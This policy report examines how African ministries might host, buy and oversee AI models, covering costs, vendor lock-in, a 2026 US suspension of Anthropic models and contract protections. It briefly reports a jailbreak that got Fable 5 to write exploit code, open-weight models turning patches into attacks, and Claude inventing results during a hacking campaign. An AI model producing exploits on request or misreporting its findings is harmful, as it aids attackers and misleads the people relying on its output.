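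Mozambique or Angola could reuse some of this work, since Portuguese is their official language. For citizens who mainly speak Makhuwa or Umbundu, somebody would have to collect texts and train or adapt a model first.

"Affordable" is also hard to check, because the paper gives no prices. Its load tests ran on one machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips. With two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model running side by side and 100 people using the service at once, half the users waited more than 23 seconds for an answer of 100 tokens, or about 75 words of English. With 500 people, half waited more than a minute. The 8-billion-parameter model was far quicker but scored much worse.

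A rough calculation shows when owning such a machine saves money. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output when rented from its developer, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Suppose each question uses 10,000 tokens of input, the maximum the Lisbon system allowed, and 300 tokens of output. The rented answer then costs

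*c* = 10,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 300 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.023

If running its own service costs a ministry *F* a year, owning is cheaper than renting above *F*/*c* questions a year. In an invented example, a ministry spends $30,000 a year on a $120,000 server that lasts four years, $60,000 on two engineers, and $10,000 on electricity, cooling and connections. *F* is then $100,000, and the break-even point is about 4.3 million questions a year, or nearly 12,000 a day. A rented model closer in size to Gervásio would normally cost less than Kimi, which would raise the break-even point further.

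Few ministries in small countries would reach that volume with one chatbot, though several ministries sharing a server might. Most would have to justify hosting by the control it gives them over the data and the service. Engineers are the largest expense and the hardest for a low-capacity state to obtain.

### How far open-weight models trail

A government that insists on running its own model gives up the strongest systems, though the best open-weight models are now only months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

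The size of the gap depends on the subject. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case all these figures understate the true gap.

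The lag also grows by a day for every day that a user keeps the same model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, so a ministry that installed it that day and kept it for a year would be 429 days behind by the same measure. This may not matter for a chatbot that reads out passport rules. The Lisbon system got its best scores with a model derived from one that Meta released in December 2024, and it still matched the commercial service in October 2025.

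A ministry is also unlikely to be able to run the model that is only three months behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as the Lisbon team's larger models were, it would take up 1,500 gigabytes. An L40 chip holds 48 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 32 of them, more than three times as many as the Lisbon machine had. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one. In practice, a small state would therefore be comparing a rented frontier model with a much smaller local one that is more than three months behind.

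### What hosting still requires

The chips come from abroad regardless of who made the model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Ten chips are a small order, but a replacement may take a long time to arrive, so a ministry would need spares.

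Running a chatbot on this scale takes little electricity. An L40 draws at most 300 watts, so ten draw at most 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. It is harder to keep the power and cooling running day and night. If a power cut shuts the chatbot down, it will be unavailable when many people want to know what is happening. Large models need dozens or hundreds of chips, which require a proper data centre.

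Skilled engineers can sometimes make up for limited equipment. When the Lisbon team ran one copy of its large model across all ten chips, the service broke down under 500 simultaneous users. The engineers then split the chips between two copies, and the service handled the load, but slowly. A ministry without such engineers might have bought a second machine or concluded that local hosting doesn't work.

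Security is probably the most demanding requirement because the work never ends. Locally run services usually rely on open-source programs, as the Lisbon system does for its search engine and for running the model. Fixes to these programs are public, so an attacker can study them to find the flaws they repair. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 do this with the Firefox browser. It turned fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. A ministry that installs updates once a quarter would give attackers weeks to do the same. With a hosted model, the provider patches its own servers, but the ministry must still maintain its application.

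Updating the model itself is optional, so a ministry can test a new version on its own questions and keep the old one if the answers get worse.

### A different country of origin

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi, GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Munga reports that users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Qwen and 83,000 of Google's models. A state that replaces an American hosted model with one it hosts itself will therefore often switch from an American supplier to a Chinese one, and may still run the new model on American chips.

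The new dependence is weaker in one important respect, since neither the vendor nor an export order can switch off a copy that a government has already downloaded. But the developer still decides whether to publish the next version and under what licence, and the copy keeps any faults and biases from its training. A government could accept these limits for years in a simple information service, but not in cyber defence, where six months without an update is a long time.

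It therefore matters which parts of a system the state builds or hosts itself. Nigeria writes its election software but imports the tablets. A ministry that runs a downloaded AI model imports both the model and the chips, but controls when and how it uses them. Neither is self-sufficient, but each could keep working for a good while during a dispute with its supplier, until the hardware wore out.

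### Skills from imperfect projects

The strongest argument for building at home is about staff experience more than equipment. INEC's history, though flattering, shows the commission getting better at judging what it needs. Its staff learned from the 2015 card readers that fingerprints alone would fail for many farmers, and asked for face recognition in the next device. They learned how to build a public tracking system from two internal ones. INEC also keeps records of its temporary officials and gives priority to those who have used BVAS devices successfully. A vendor can supply a better machine than a commission's engineers could make, but the vendor's staff tend to take their experience of the last election with them when they leave.

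A state can become a better buyer of technology even through an imperfect project. This does not excuse every failure, because the one that taught INEC about folders also reduced public trust in elections. A ministry would do better to learn on a service where a breakdown only means that people have to make a phone call.

Political hiring could waste the whole investment. In Mail & Guardian, Onyango and Ondiek described political influence on technical jobs even in Nigeria, where INEC appeared to put specialists first. They want laws that set qualifications for these jobs and independent bodies that check how commissions fill them. They also praise Cameroon for a plan that combines equipment with extensive training for election officers. Without protections against political hiring, a government may find it easier to control an in-house team than a foreign company.

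The Lisbon researchers wrote a test to check their own system and also used it on the commercial chatbot. They knew almost nothing about the technology inside that chatbot, and there was no automatic way to test it, so they typed the questions into its web page by hand and scored the replies. A government buying a chatbot could write a similar test for any supplier's product without owning any chips.

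## What changes when the imported system is a frontier AI model

Most African countries rely on American companies for computing power, funding and expertise in AI, according to policy specialists cited by iAfrica. Their governments therefore tend to get frontier AI as a hosted service, and in 2026 some began receiving it free under agreements with the companies that make it.

### What the companies now provide

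In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic describes it as its first formal agreement with an African government to cover several sectors. The company will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government programmers get training, Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and API credits, which let their programs use the model for free. The memorandum also incorporates an earlier education deal that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators.

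Kenya followed on 22 September, signing a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York. According to *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (Capital FM, 2026), it covers skills, research, AI safety and evaluation, and uses in the public sector, education and health. It also lets individual ministries develop their own programmes with Anthropic. Kenya had been looking for such partners for months. *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in June that President Ruto hoped to host a training academy run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley, according to *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026).

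The Gates Foundation, the American philanthropy that has long funded health programmes in Africa, pays for much of the rest.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon1000, January 2026 | AI tools for 1,000 primary clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda | Gates Foundation and OpenAI, $50 million in money, technology and support |
| Rwanda and Anthropic, February 2026 | Help for the health ministry, tools for government programmers, licences for educators | Anthropic supplies credits, licences and training |
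| Gates Foundation and Anthropic, May 2026 | Programmes in health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, in the United States and abroad | $200 million over four years, half from each |
| Kenya and Anthropic, September 2026 | A framework for later programmes | Depends on what each ministry agrees |

Only part of the $200 million will reach Africa. Anthropic says the largest part of the work is health in low- and middle-income countries, including helping health ministries use their data to detect outbreaks and decide where to send staff and supplies. The foundation is providing its half as grants and expertise, and Anthropic is providing its half as Claude credits and technical support.

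### A new form of tied aid?

For decades after the Second World War, wealthy countries commonly gave "tied aid", which the recipient had to spend on the donor country's goods. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that this raised the cost of projects by 15 to 30 per cent. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, argues that donated AI credits could have a similar effect without any such condition. The credits work with only one supplier. While they last, a ministry's staff learn that supplier's tools, and engineers connect the ministry's records to them. When the credits run out, the ministry can legally switch suppliers, but switching may be expensive.

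This is the same vendor lock-in that election commissions faced, except that switching may be easier. One language model can usually read text written by another, whereas fingerprint-matching programs often can't read each other's templates. An educator who types questions into a chat window could change supplier in an afternoon, but a health ministry that has linked its medical records, forms and training courses to one company's service would need much longer. A ministry could apply George's test to each project by asking whether the data, connections and working methods would stay useful after a change of provider.

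Outsiders can see few of the terms of Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic. George notes that the public announcement does not specify how the parties will handle data, what Rwanda will pay after the credits end, or how it can leave. In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, Sofi (2026) points out that the memorandum is non-binding and that no parliament, court or international body had to review it. Sofi contrasts this with clinical trials, where review boards protect patients who are not party to the deal between a drug company and a ministry. A non-binding agreement leaves Rwanda free to walk away, but gives it little to enforce if Anthropic raises its prices or retires a model that clinics use.

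Kenya's public terms go further on data. Kenyan law will govern any access to government data under future programmes, and the declaration does not change the state's authority over that data. These terms would not keep a service running or limit its price.

George also links these deals to a change in ordinary aid. By August 2026, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, some of which provide money in exchange for data. Uganda's agreement gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, although it calls for removing personal identifiers from shared data. American senators have asked whether companies could train AI on such data. The State Department says neither the government nor private American companies receive information that identifies patients. Kenya's agreement, worth about $2.5 billion, went ahead provisionally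 in October after a Court of Appeal ruling, while a legal challenge continued.

It is easy to see why a clinic would accept the help. Sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly six million health workers, and Rwanda has one for every 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's shortage threshold. George thinks AI tools could do real good there. Sofi agrees that Rwanda will probably benefit, and calls its decision "a calculated bet" on attracting technology partners early. A specialist quoted in Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future or its dependence?* welcomed the access the memorandum gives educators. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation presents it as a way to fit outside help to the country's own priorities.

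Some of what the money pays for should also remain useful if a government changes supplier. A Gates Foundation director told Reuters that governments' fears of lock-in had shaped the programme with Anthropic, which will release its African-language datasets openly. Anyone could use them to improve a competing model.

African governments have other offers to consider. *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026) lists a $1 billion fund from the United Arab Emirates, a €58 million British fund for the global South, a partnership between Kenya, Italy and India, and a Chinese pledge of $50 billion that includes digital projects. Kenya's electoral commission had no such choice in 2012, when Canada picked the supplier. A ministry can ask for better terms when several companies want its business, but it has to ask before its staff have built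 everything on one company's system.

### An election kit and a hosted model

An imported biometric verification kit and an imported hosted frontier model differ in ways that affect how far a government's experience with the first applies to the second.

| | Election kit | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The commission owns the device, though often not its software | The ministry has an account, plus its own documents and instructions |
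| Changes | The commission can freeze the software before polling day | The vendor can change the model, its filters or its terms at any time |
| Specification | A tester can count rejected fingers and missed duplicates | A tester can try only a sample of the questions people may ask |
| Errors | A voter turned away complains at once, but false matches stay hidden | A wrong answer usually reads like a right one |
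| Other users | Each commission has its own devices | Users all over the world share one service |
| Cutting it off | The vendor can withhold data, passwords or support | The vendor, a cloud company or their government can end access within hours |

Because Kenya owned its Idemia tablets, its election commission could keep using them with Smartmatic's software in 2022. A ministry that lost access to a hosted AI model would keep its web pages, its instructions to the model and its test questions, but it could use them only after connecting another model.

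The vendor is also free to change the terms of service. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company admitted that the change had "real costs" with customers. A ministry that had promised patients a shorter retention period would have had to break its promise or stay with an older model.

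Buyers can specify parts of a model's job, such as the languages it must handle or how quickly it must reply, but it is much harder to specify that it must give a nurse sound advice. Even the developers are unsure what a model will do in unusual cases. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot warned users of Kimi K3 that the model might make unexpected decisions on their behalf in ambiguous situations, and advised them to set explicit limits. The ministry then has to write those limits, which takes some of the same expertise as writing a specification.

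Errors are also harder to notice. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a hacking campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude overstated its findings and invented results, so the hackers had to check its output by hand, which they knew enough to do. A community health worker who consults a chatbot because no doctor is available is less likely to spot an invented dosage. Election technology has hidden errors too, such as duplicates that a matching engine misses, but people can look for those afterwards in the stored register.

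Users who share one service also lose it at the same time. If 1,000 clinics each have a separate device that is out of order on 2 per cent of days, about 20 clinics have no working device on a typical day, and the chance that even 50 have none at once is negligible if the faults are independent. If all 1,000 clinics instead use one hosted model that is unavailable on 2 per cent of days, they still lose about 7,300 days of service a year between them, but the whole country loses it on the same seven days or so, and a neighbouring clinic can't help. Repairs also reach everyone at once, which would have helped Kenya in 2013, when engineers had to deal with kits scattered over thousands of polling stations.

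### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 a vendor's home government cut off access to a frontier model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5.21 p.m. in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It was 11.21 p.m. in Kigali and past midnight in Nairobi. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's other models, including Opus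 4.8, kept working.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

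A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the most likely basis as a 2018 export control law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but those concerned particular buyers. Applying one to every non-American in the world was unprecedented. A health ministry that lost access had no published order or stated reason to respond to.

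Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Engadget 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). On 30 June the department ended the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could restore it there. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, American and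 foreign.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to inspect requests and block those that look dangerous. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When a request was blocked, the system notified the user and sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Rwanda's government programmers use Claude for this sort of work. If any of them had chosen Fable 5, some of their requests would now go to another model because of a settlement between Anthropic and the American government.

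Subscribers to Claude Pro, the type of licence that Rwanda's educators received, could use Fable 5 within their plan until 7 July, for up to half their weekly allowance. After that, it would cost them extra credits.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised American officials early access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that a model may in practice need the American government's consent before a foreign buyer, such as a ministry in Nairobi, can use it, although no statute required this.

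### What the Pentagon feared about its own vendor

The US government has also worried about a vendor's control over a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in government work. Michael Aaron Cody notes that officials had previously reserved this label for companies beholden to the Chinese or Russian government. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

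On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

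The California ruling is a good reason to doubt that fear of tampering was the Pentagon's only motive, but that fear has a sound technical basis. A company that trains, updates and hosts a model can change how the model behaves, and the customer may not be able to tell. The Pentagon has far more engineers than any African health ministry, and it can get orders against the company from American courts. If a buyer in that position says it cannot rely on a vendor's restraint, a low-capacity state should not rely on it either.

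The dispute also shows that a vendor's control can protect people from the buyer. Sofi worries about AI deals that move from health into law enforcement, and describes surveillance systems in Africa that governments bought for public safety and then used to track political opponents. In such a case, a company that kept the power to refuse such uses would benefit citizens. A government that demands full control over an imported model may want protection from foreign interference, or it may want nobody to be able to stop it. Cheeseman and colleagues ask whether anything restrains a government from misusing an election commission's system, and that question is just as useful for imported AI.

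### How serious was the June cut-off?

The June suspension looks minor. It lasted 18 days. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the suspension began, so no ministry could have built a working public service on it. Customers could go back to the model they had used the week before or switch to a competitor's.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order was bound to fail. GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed on sale, so the order mostly gave OpenAI an advantage and deprived American defenders of a good tool. He compares it with the 1990s, when US officials treated strong encryption as a munition and then gave up because they could not contain published mathematics. He writes that a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds.

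Cody may well be right that such orders do little to stop hackers, but this one cut off foreign users completely within hours. The Fable 5 file stayed on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and nobody abroad had a copy to fall back on. The customers who lost least were already using another model, either a rival's or an open-weight copy of their own.

The other models stayed available because the order named only two. By Anthropic's account, the same jailbreak evidence could have justified action against several competitors, and the company warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A ministry therefore can't safely assume that GPT-5.5 will stay available. An order covering every leading American model would leave it with Chinese services or models it could run itself.

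Election vendors had similar power long before AI companies did, and Idemia's refusal to release the voter data in 2022 was probably more dangerous for Kenya than anything that happened in June 2026. But Kenya could bargain and settle with Idemia directly, because it owed the company money, owned the tablets and was a party to the contract. In June 2026, Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department, and the customers who had lost the service had no part in the settlement.

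The harm from an 18-day cut-off depends on the task. If the cut-off came at a random time in a five-year electoral cycle, it would include polling day about 1 per cent of the time (18 days out of 1,826). A commission that used a hosted model to check results forms would probably never notice, but if the cut-off did include polling day, the commission would lose the system on the one day it was needed. A clinic would certainly lose the system for 18 days, and the harm on each day would be bad but not irreparable. The timing may not be random, since a foreign government that wanted to pressure a country would know its election date.

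Woodward and Rogoyski treat the June order as proof of a danger that writers on technology had previously discussed in theory. They call access to frontier models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw "without regard to alliances". Their main concern is cyber defence, and they say the exposure lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. That exposure will grow if defenders come to need the best models. They add that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain a model, and a ministry can improve both without owning a model.

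*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026), presented in Addis Ababa while the suspension was in force, discusses models that African states never received. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the early members of the restricted programme for Mythos, and NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency joined later. Gorsky found no African government, operator or university among the members. Gorsky distinguishes this "gating" by developers, which no African decision can undo, from Africa's dependence on Chinese network equipment, which governments chose for its price and financing and can still reconsider.

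Anthropic expected companies to build comparable models within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Gorsky therefore thinks long programmes of education or data-centre building will come too late for this threat. He recommends joining international arrangements to share information on attacks, adopting European safety frameworks, and negotiating with the laboratories. Kenya's September declaration, which covers AI safety and evaluation, could be a first step towards those negotiations.

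By the summer, the forecast looked a little early. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 test tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. A defender in Addis Ababa already faces attackers who can download a fairly capable model, but still cannot obtain the strongest tool for finding the same weaknesses first.

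### Which election lessons carry over

The lesson about timing carries over best. Election commissions had the most power over vendors before they signed contracts, and a ministry has the most power over an AI company before it accepts the company's offer of credits. Ministries can act on this more easily than election commissions could, because most public services have no deadline as fixed as an election. If the price or the terms are bad, a tax office can delay its chatbot for a year.

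Paper backups can also help when an AI model fails, provided there are staff to use them. When the kits failed in Kenya and Uganda, officials turned to the printed register, which any polling clerk could use. A clinic can keep paper forms in the same way, but if a model has been doing work for which the clinic never had staff, there may be nobody to take over. The countries that most need the tool are therefore likely to have the weakest fallback, so a clinic should keep practising whatever it did before.

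Switching suppliers protects a government less with AI models than it did with election equipment. Election vendors are spread across many countries, so a commission that changed vendors usually moved to one under a different government's jurisdiction. The leading hosted models are mostly American. A ministry with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would be protected if either company failed or raised its prices, but a single US government order could apply to both.

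A formal technology agreement with the United States might not help Kenya much either. Munga argues for one like those Washington has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, and it could bring investment and clearer rules. But all four countries had such agreements by June 2026, and the order barred their citizens along with everyone else. Kenya would need a specific promise of continued access, and would have to judge whether a later administration would keep it.

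Paper records, which can be used to check election software, can be used to check an AI model on only some tasks. Kenya's Supreme Court could trust the 2022 results because anyone could compare a scanned form with the total. A ministry can do the same when a model copies figures from a form or sorts letters by subject, since a clerk can look at the original. A model's advice on a patient's symptoms has no original to compare it with. The nearest equivalent is a second opinion from a doctor, but the model was brought in because doctors were scarce. Governments with few specialists would be wise to start with work that an ordinary official can verify.

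Keeping records is easier with AI than it was with election servers. In 2017 the Kenyan judges could not get usable logs from the commission. With a chatbot, each question and answer normally passes through the ministry's own application, which can save a copy in the country. An official investigating a complaint can then read the citizen's exact question and the model's exact answer. The saved copy will not show why the model gave that answer, and the vendor may have replaced the model before anyone investigates.

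## How a state without its own experts can oversee an AI vendor

A ministry can save a chatbot's questions and answers on its own, but it depends on the vendor to tell it when a model has changed and to let it keep using the old one. The best evidence of what a powerful customer can get comes from the US government. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, finished a standard contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause took effect on 19 October.

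### What the US government obtained

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides the vendor's terms of service, including any that a customer accepts by clicking a button. A ministry that opens an account online without such a clause gets the vendor's terms.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the US government may run its own automated tests for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may stop using a model at any time. A more detailed earlier draft allowed unannounced tests with secret questions, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy matters because a vendor that knows the questions can prepare for them.

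The rules on model changes have gaps. A vendor must report within seven days any change that makes the model noticeably less accurate or less safe. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, so the customer may already have used the worse model for weeks. Before a vendor replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The clause doesn't let the government keep the old version.

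Even these terms took the GSA three published versions. A June draft already let vendors keep trade secrets out of the documents they hand over and gave them a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final clause also caps what a vendor owes towards removing a failed system at 25 per cent of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

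### What a small buyer can ask for, and from whom

Most African ministries will buy AI through an integrator, which limits what any contract can achieve. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told the GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to the models' developers. The final clause partly reflects this limit. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement.

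A small buyer should therefore ask each party for the things that party controls.

| Protection | Who controls it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The ministry | An application that saves every question, answer and model version on a server at home |
| Audit access | The ministry and the integrator | The right to test the live service, bring in outside evaluators and publish their findings |
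| Escrow | The integrator | A deposit of the application's code, its instructions to the model and its search index |
| Local jurisdiction and liability | The integrator | A contract under national law, with a guarantee from a local bank |
| Handover and exit | The integrator, partly the developer | Files in standard formats, a paid handover period and written proof of deletion |
| Change notice | The developer | The developer's own notices, passed on within days |
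| Version freezing | The developer | A named version with a published retirement date, or an open-weight copy |
| Data location | The developer or cloud company | A list of the countries where the data go, or a model on the ministry's own computers |

Escrow means something different for AI systems than it did for election kits. A frontier developer is very unlikely to deposit its model's weights, its most valuable property, and few states could run them. But the code that connects the model to the ministry's records is small enough to deposit and run elsewhere.

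The developers' published practice is more generous in giving notice than in letting customers keep a fixed version. On 30 September Anthropic told customers that a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, and named a replacement. Customers had 61 days, about twice the American minimum, to compare the two. After that date nobody could use the old version, whatever a local integrator had promised. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its testing tools to shut down on the same day, so a ministry that had built its tests on them would have had to rebuild them. A ministry would be safer keeping its test questions and answers in a plain spreadsheet.

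Anthropic's published data terms can change too. In June, it began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. A ministry that needs to control where its data go can't rely on a promise about the current version. Storing the logs at home doesn't stop the text from being sent abroad to a hosted model. The June draft of the American clause limited where vendors could hold government data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A small state may have to run an open-weight model to get the same result.

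The American clause requires vendors to delete the government's data when a contract ends, including anything made from it, such as "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a document's meaning, which search tools use.) Zava suggests agreeing on the form of the deletion record before signing, when doing so costs the vendor almost nothing. Without that agreement, the record may cover only the files the customer uploaded.

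A small state may not get these terms, mainly because losing its business would hardly matter to the vendor. If the service comes free under an aid agreement, the ministry also has no payment to withhold. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that when the model, its documents and the affected people are in three different countries, each company can truthfully say that the duty belongs to another. But a vendor that already gives Washington a notice of changes can email a copy to Kigali with little extra work. The GSA clause is public, so a ministry can attach it to a tender and ask bidders to mark the paragraphs they refuse. The answers would show the ministry which protections it has to provide for itself.

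### How a small team can test a system

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work on AI audits at the Eticas Foundation, call the AI black box "largely a myth". They have repeatedly assessed systems using results, public evidence and experiments. They overstate the point a little, since outside tests can miss a security hole that an attacker would find. But a small team can check whether a system correctly answers the questions people normally ask.

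Suppose a ministry runs a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. Two officials who know the rules collect 300 real questions from letters and call records, remove the names and write down the right answers. Before the test, they agree on what counts as a serious error, such as telling an eligible person not to apply. A colleague asks the chatbot the questions on the same page the public uses, because a vendor's demonstration may run on a different setup. The officials then mark the answers.

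If they find no serious errors, the chatbot may still make them. As with the random check of polling stations, *n* randomly chosen cases will contain no error with a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the true error rate. The highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

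This is roughly 3/*n*. For 300 cases it comes to 0.99 per cent, or about 10,000 serious errors in a million decisions.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in a million decisions | Time to mark, at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |

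A small team can test 300 cases in a few days and 3,000 in a month or two. If it finds one error in 300, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6 per cent. The team can't realistically show by testing alone that errors are rarer than one in 10,000. If one mistake in 10,000 would be intolerable, someone has to check the individual decisions.

The formula also works only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the test questions are in the official language, 15 per cent in a second language and 5 per cent in a third, and the chatbot makes no serious errors.

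| Language of the question | Cases | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 240 | 1.2% |
| Second language | 45 | 6.4% |
| Third language | 15 | 18% |

The chatbot could give dangerous answers to nearly one in five speakers of the third language and still have an excellent overall score. The ministry needs about 300 questions in each language to make the same claim for all three groups. People who speak each language at home should write its questions, because a translation of an official's question is seldom what a farmer would type. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that published tests are limited or absent for most African languages, so a ministry often has no existing questions to borrow.

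Vendors tend to offer a single impressive score. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's model for predicting which children were at risk. It scored 0.94 out of 1, meaning it had a 94 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen child whom the state later separated from their family above one whom it didn't. But separation was rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000, and at the threshold officials used for alerts, the model flagged only 73 per cent of those children.

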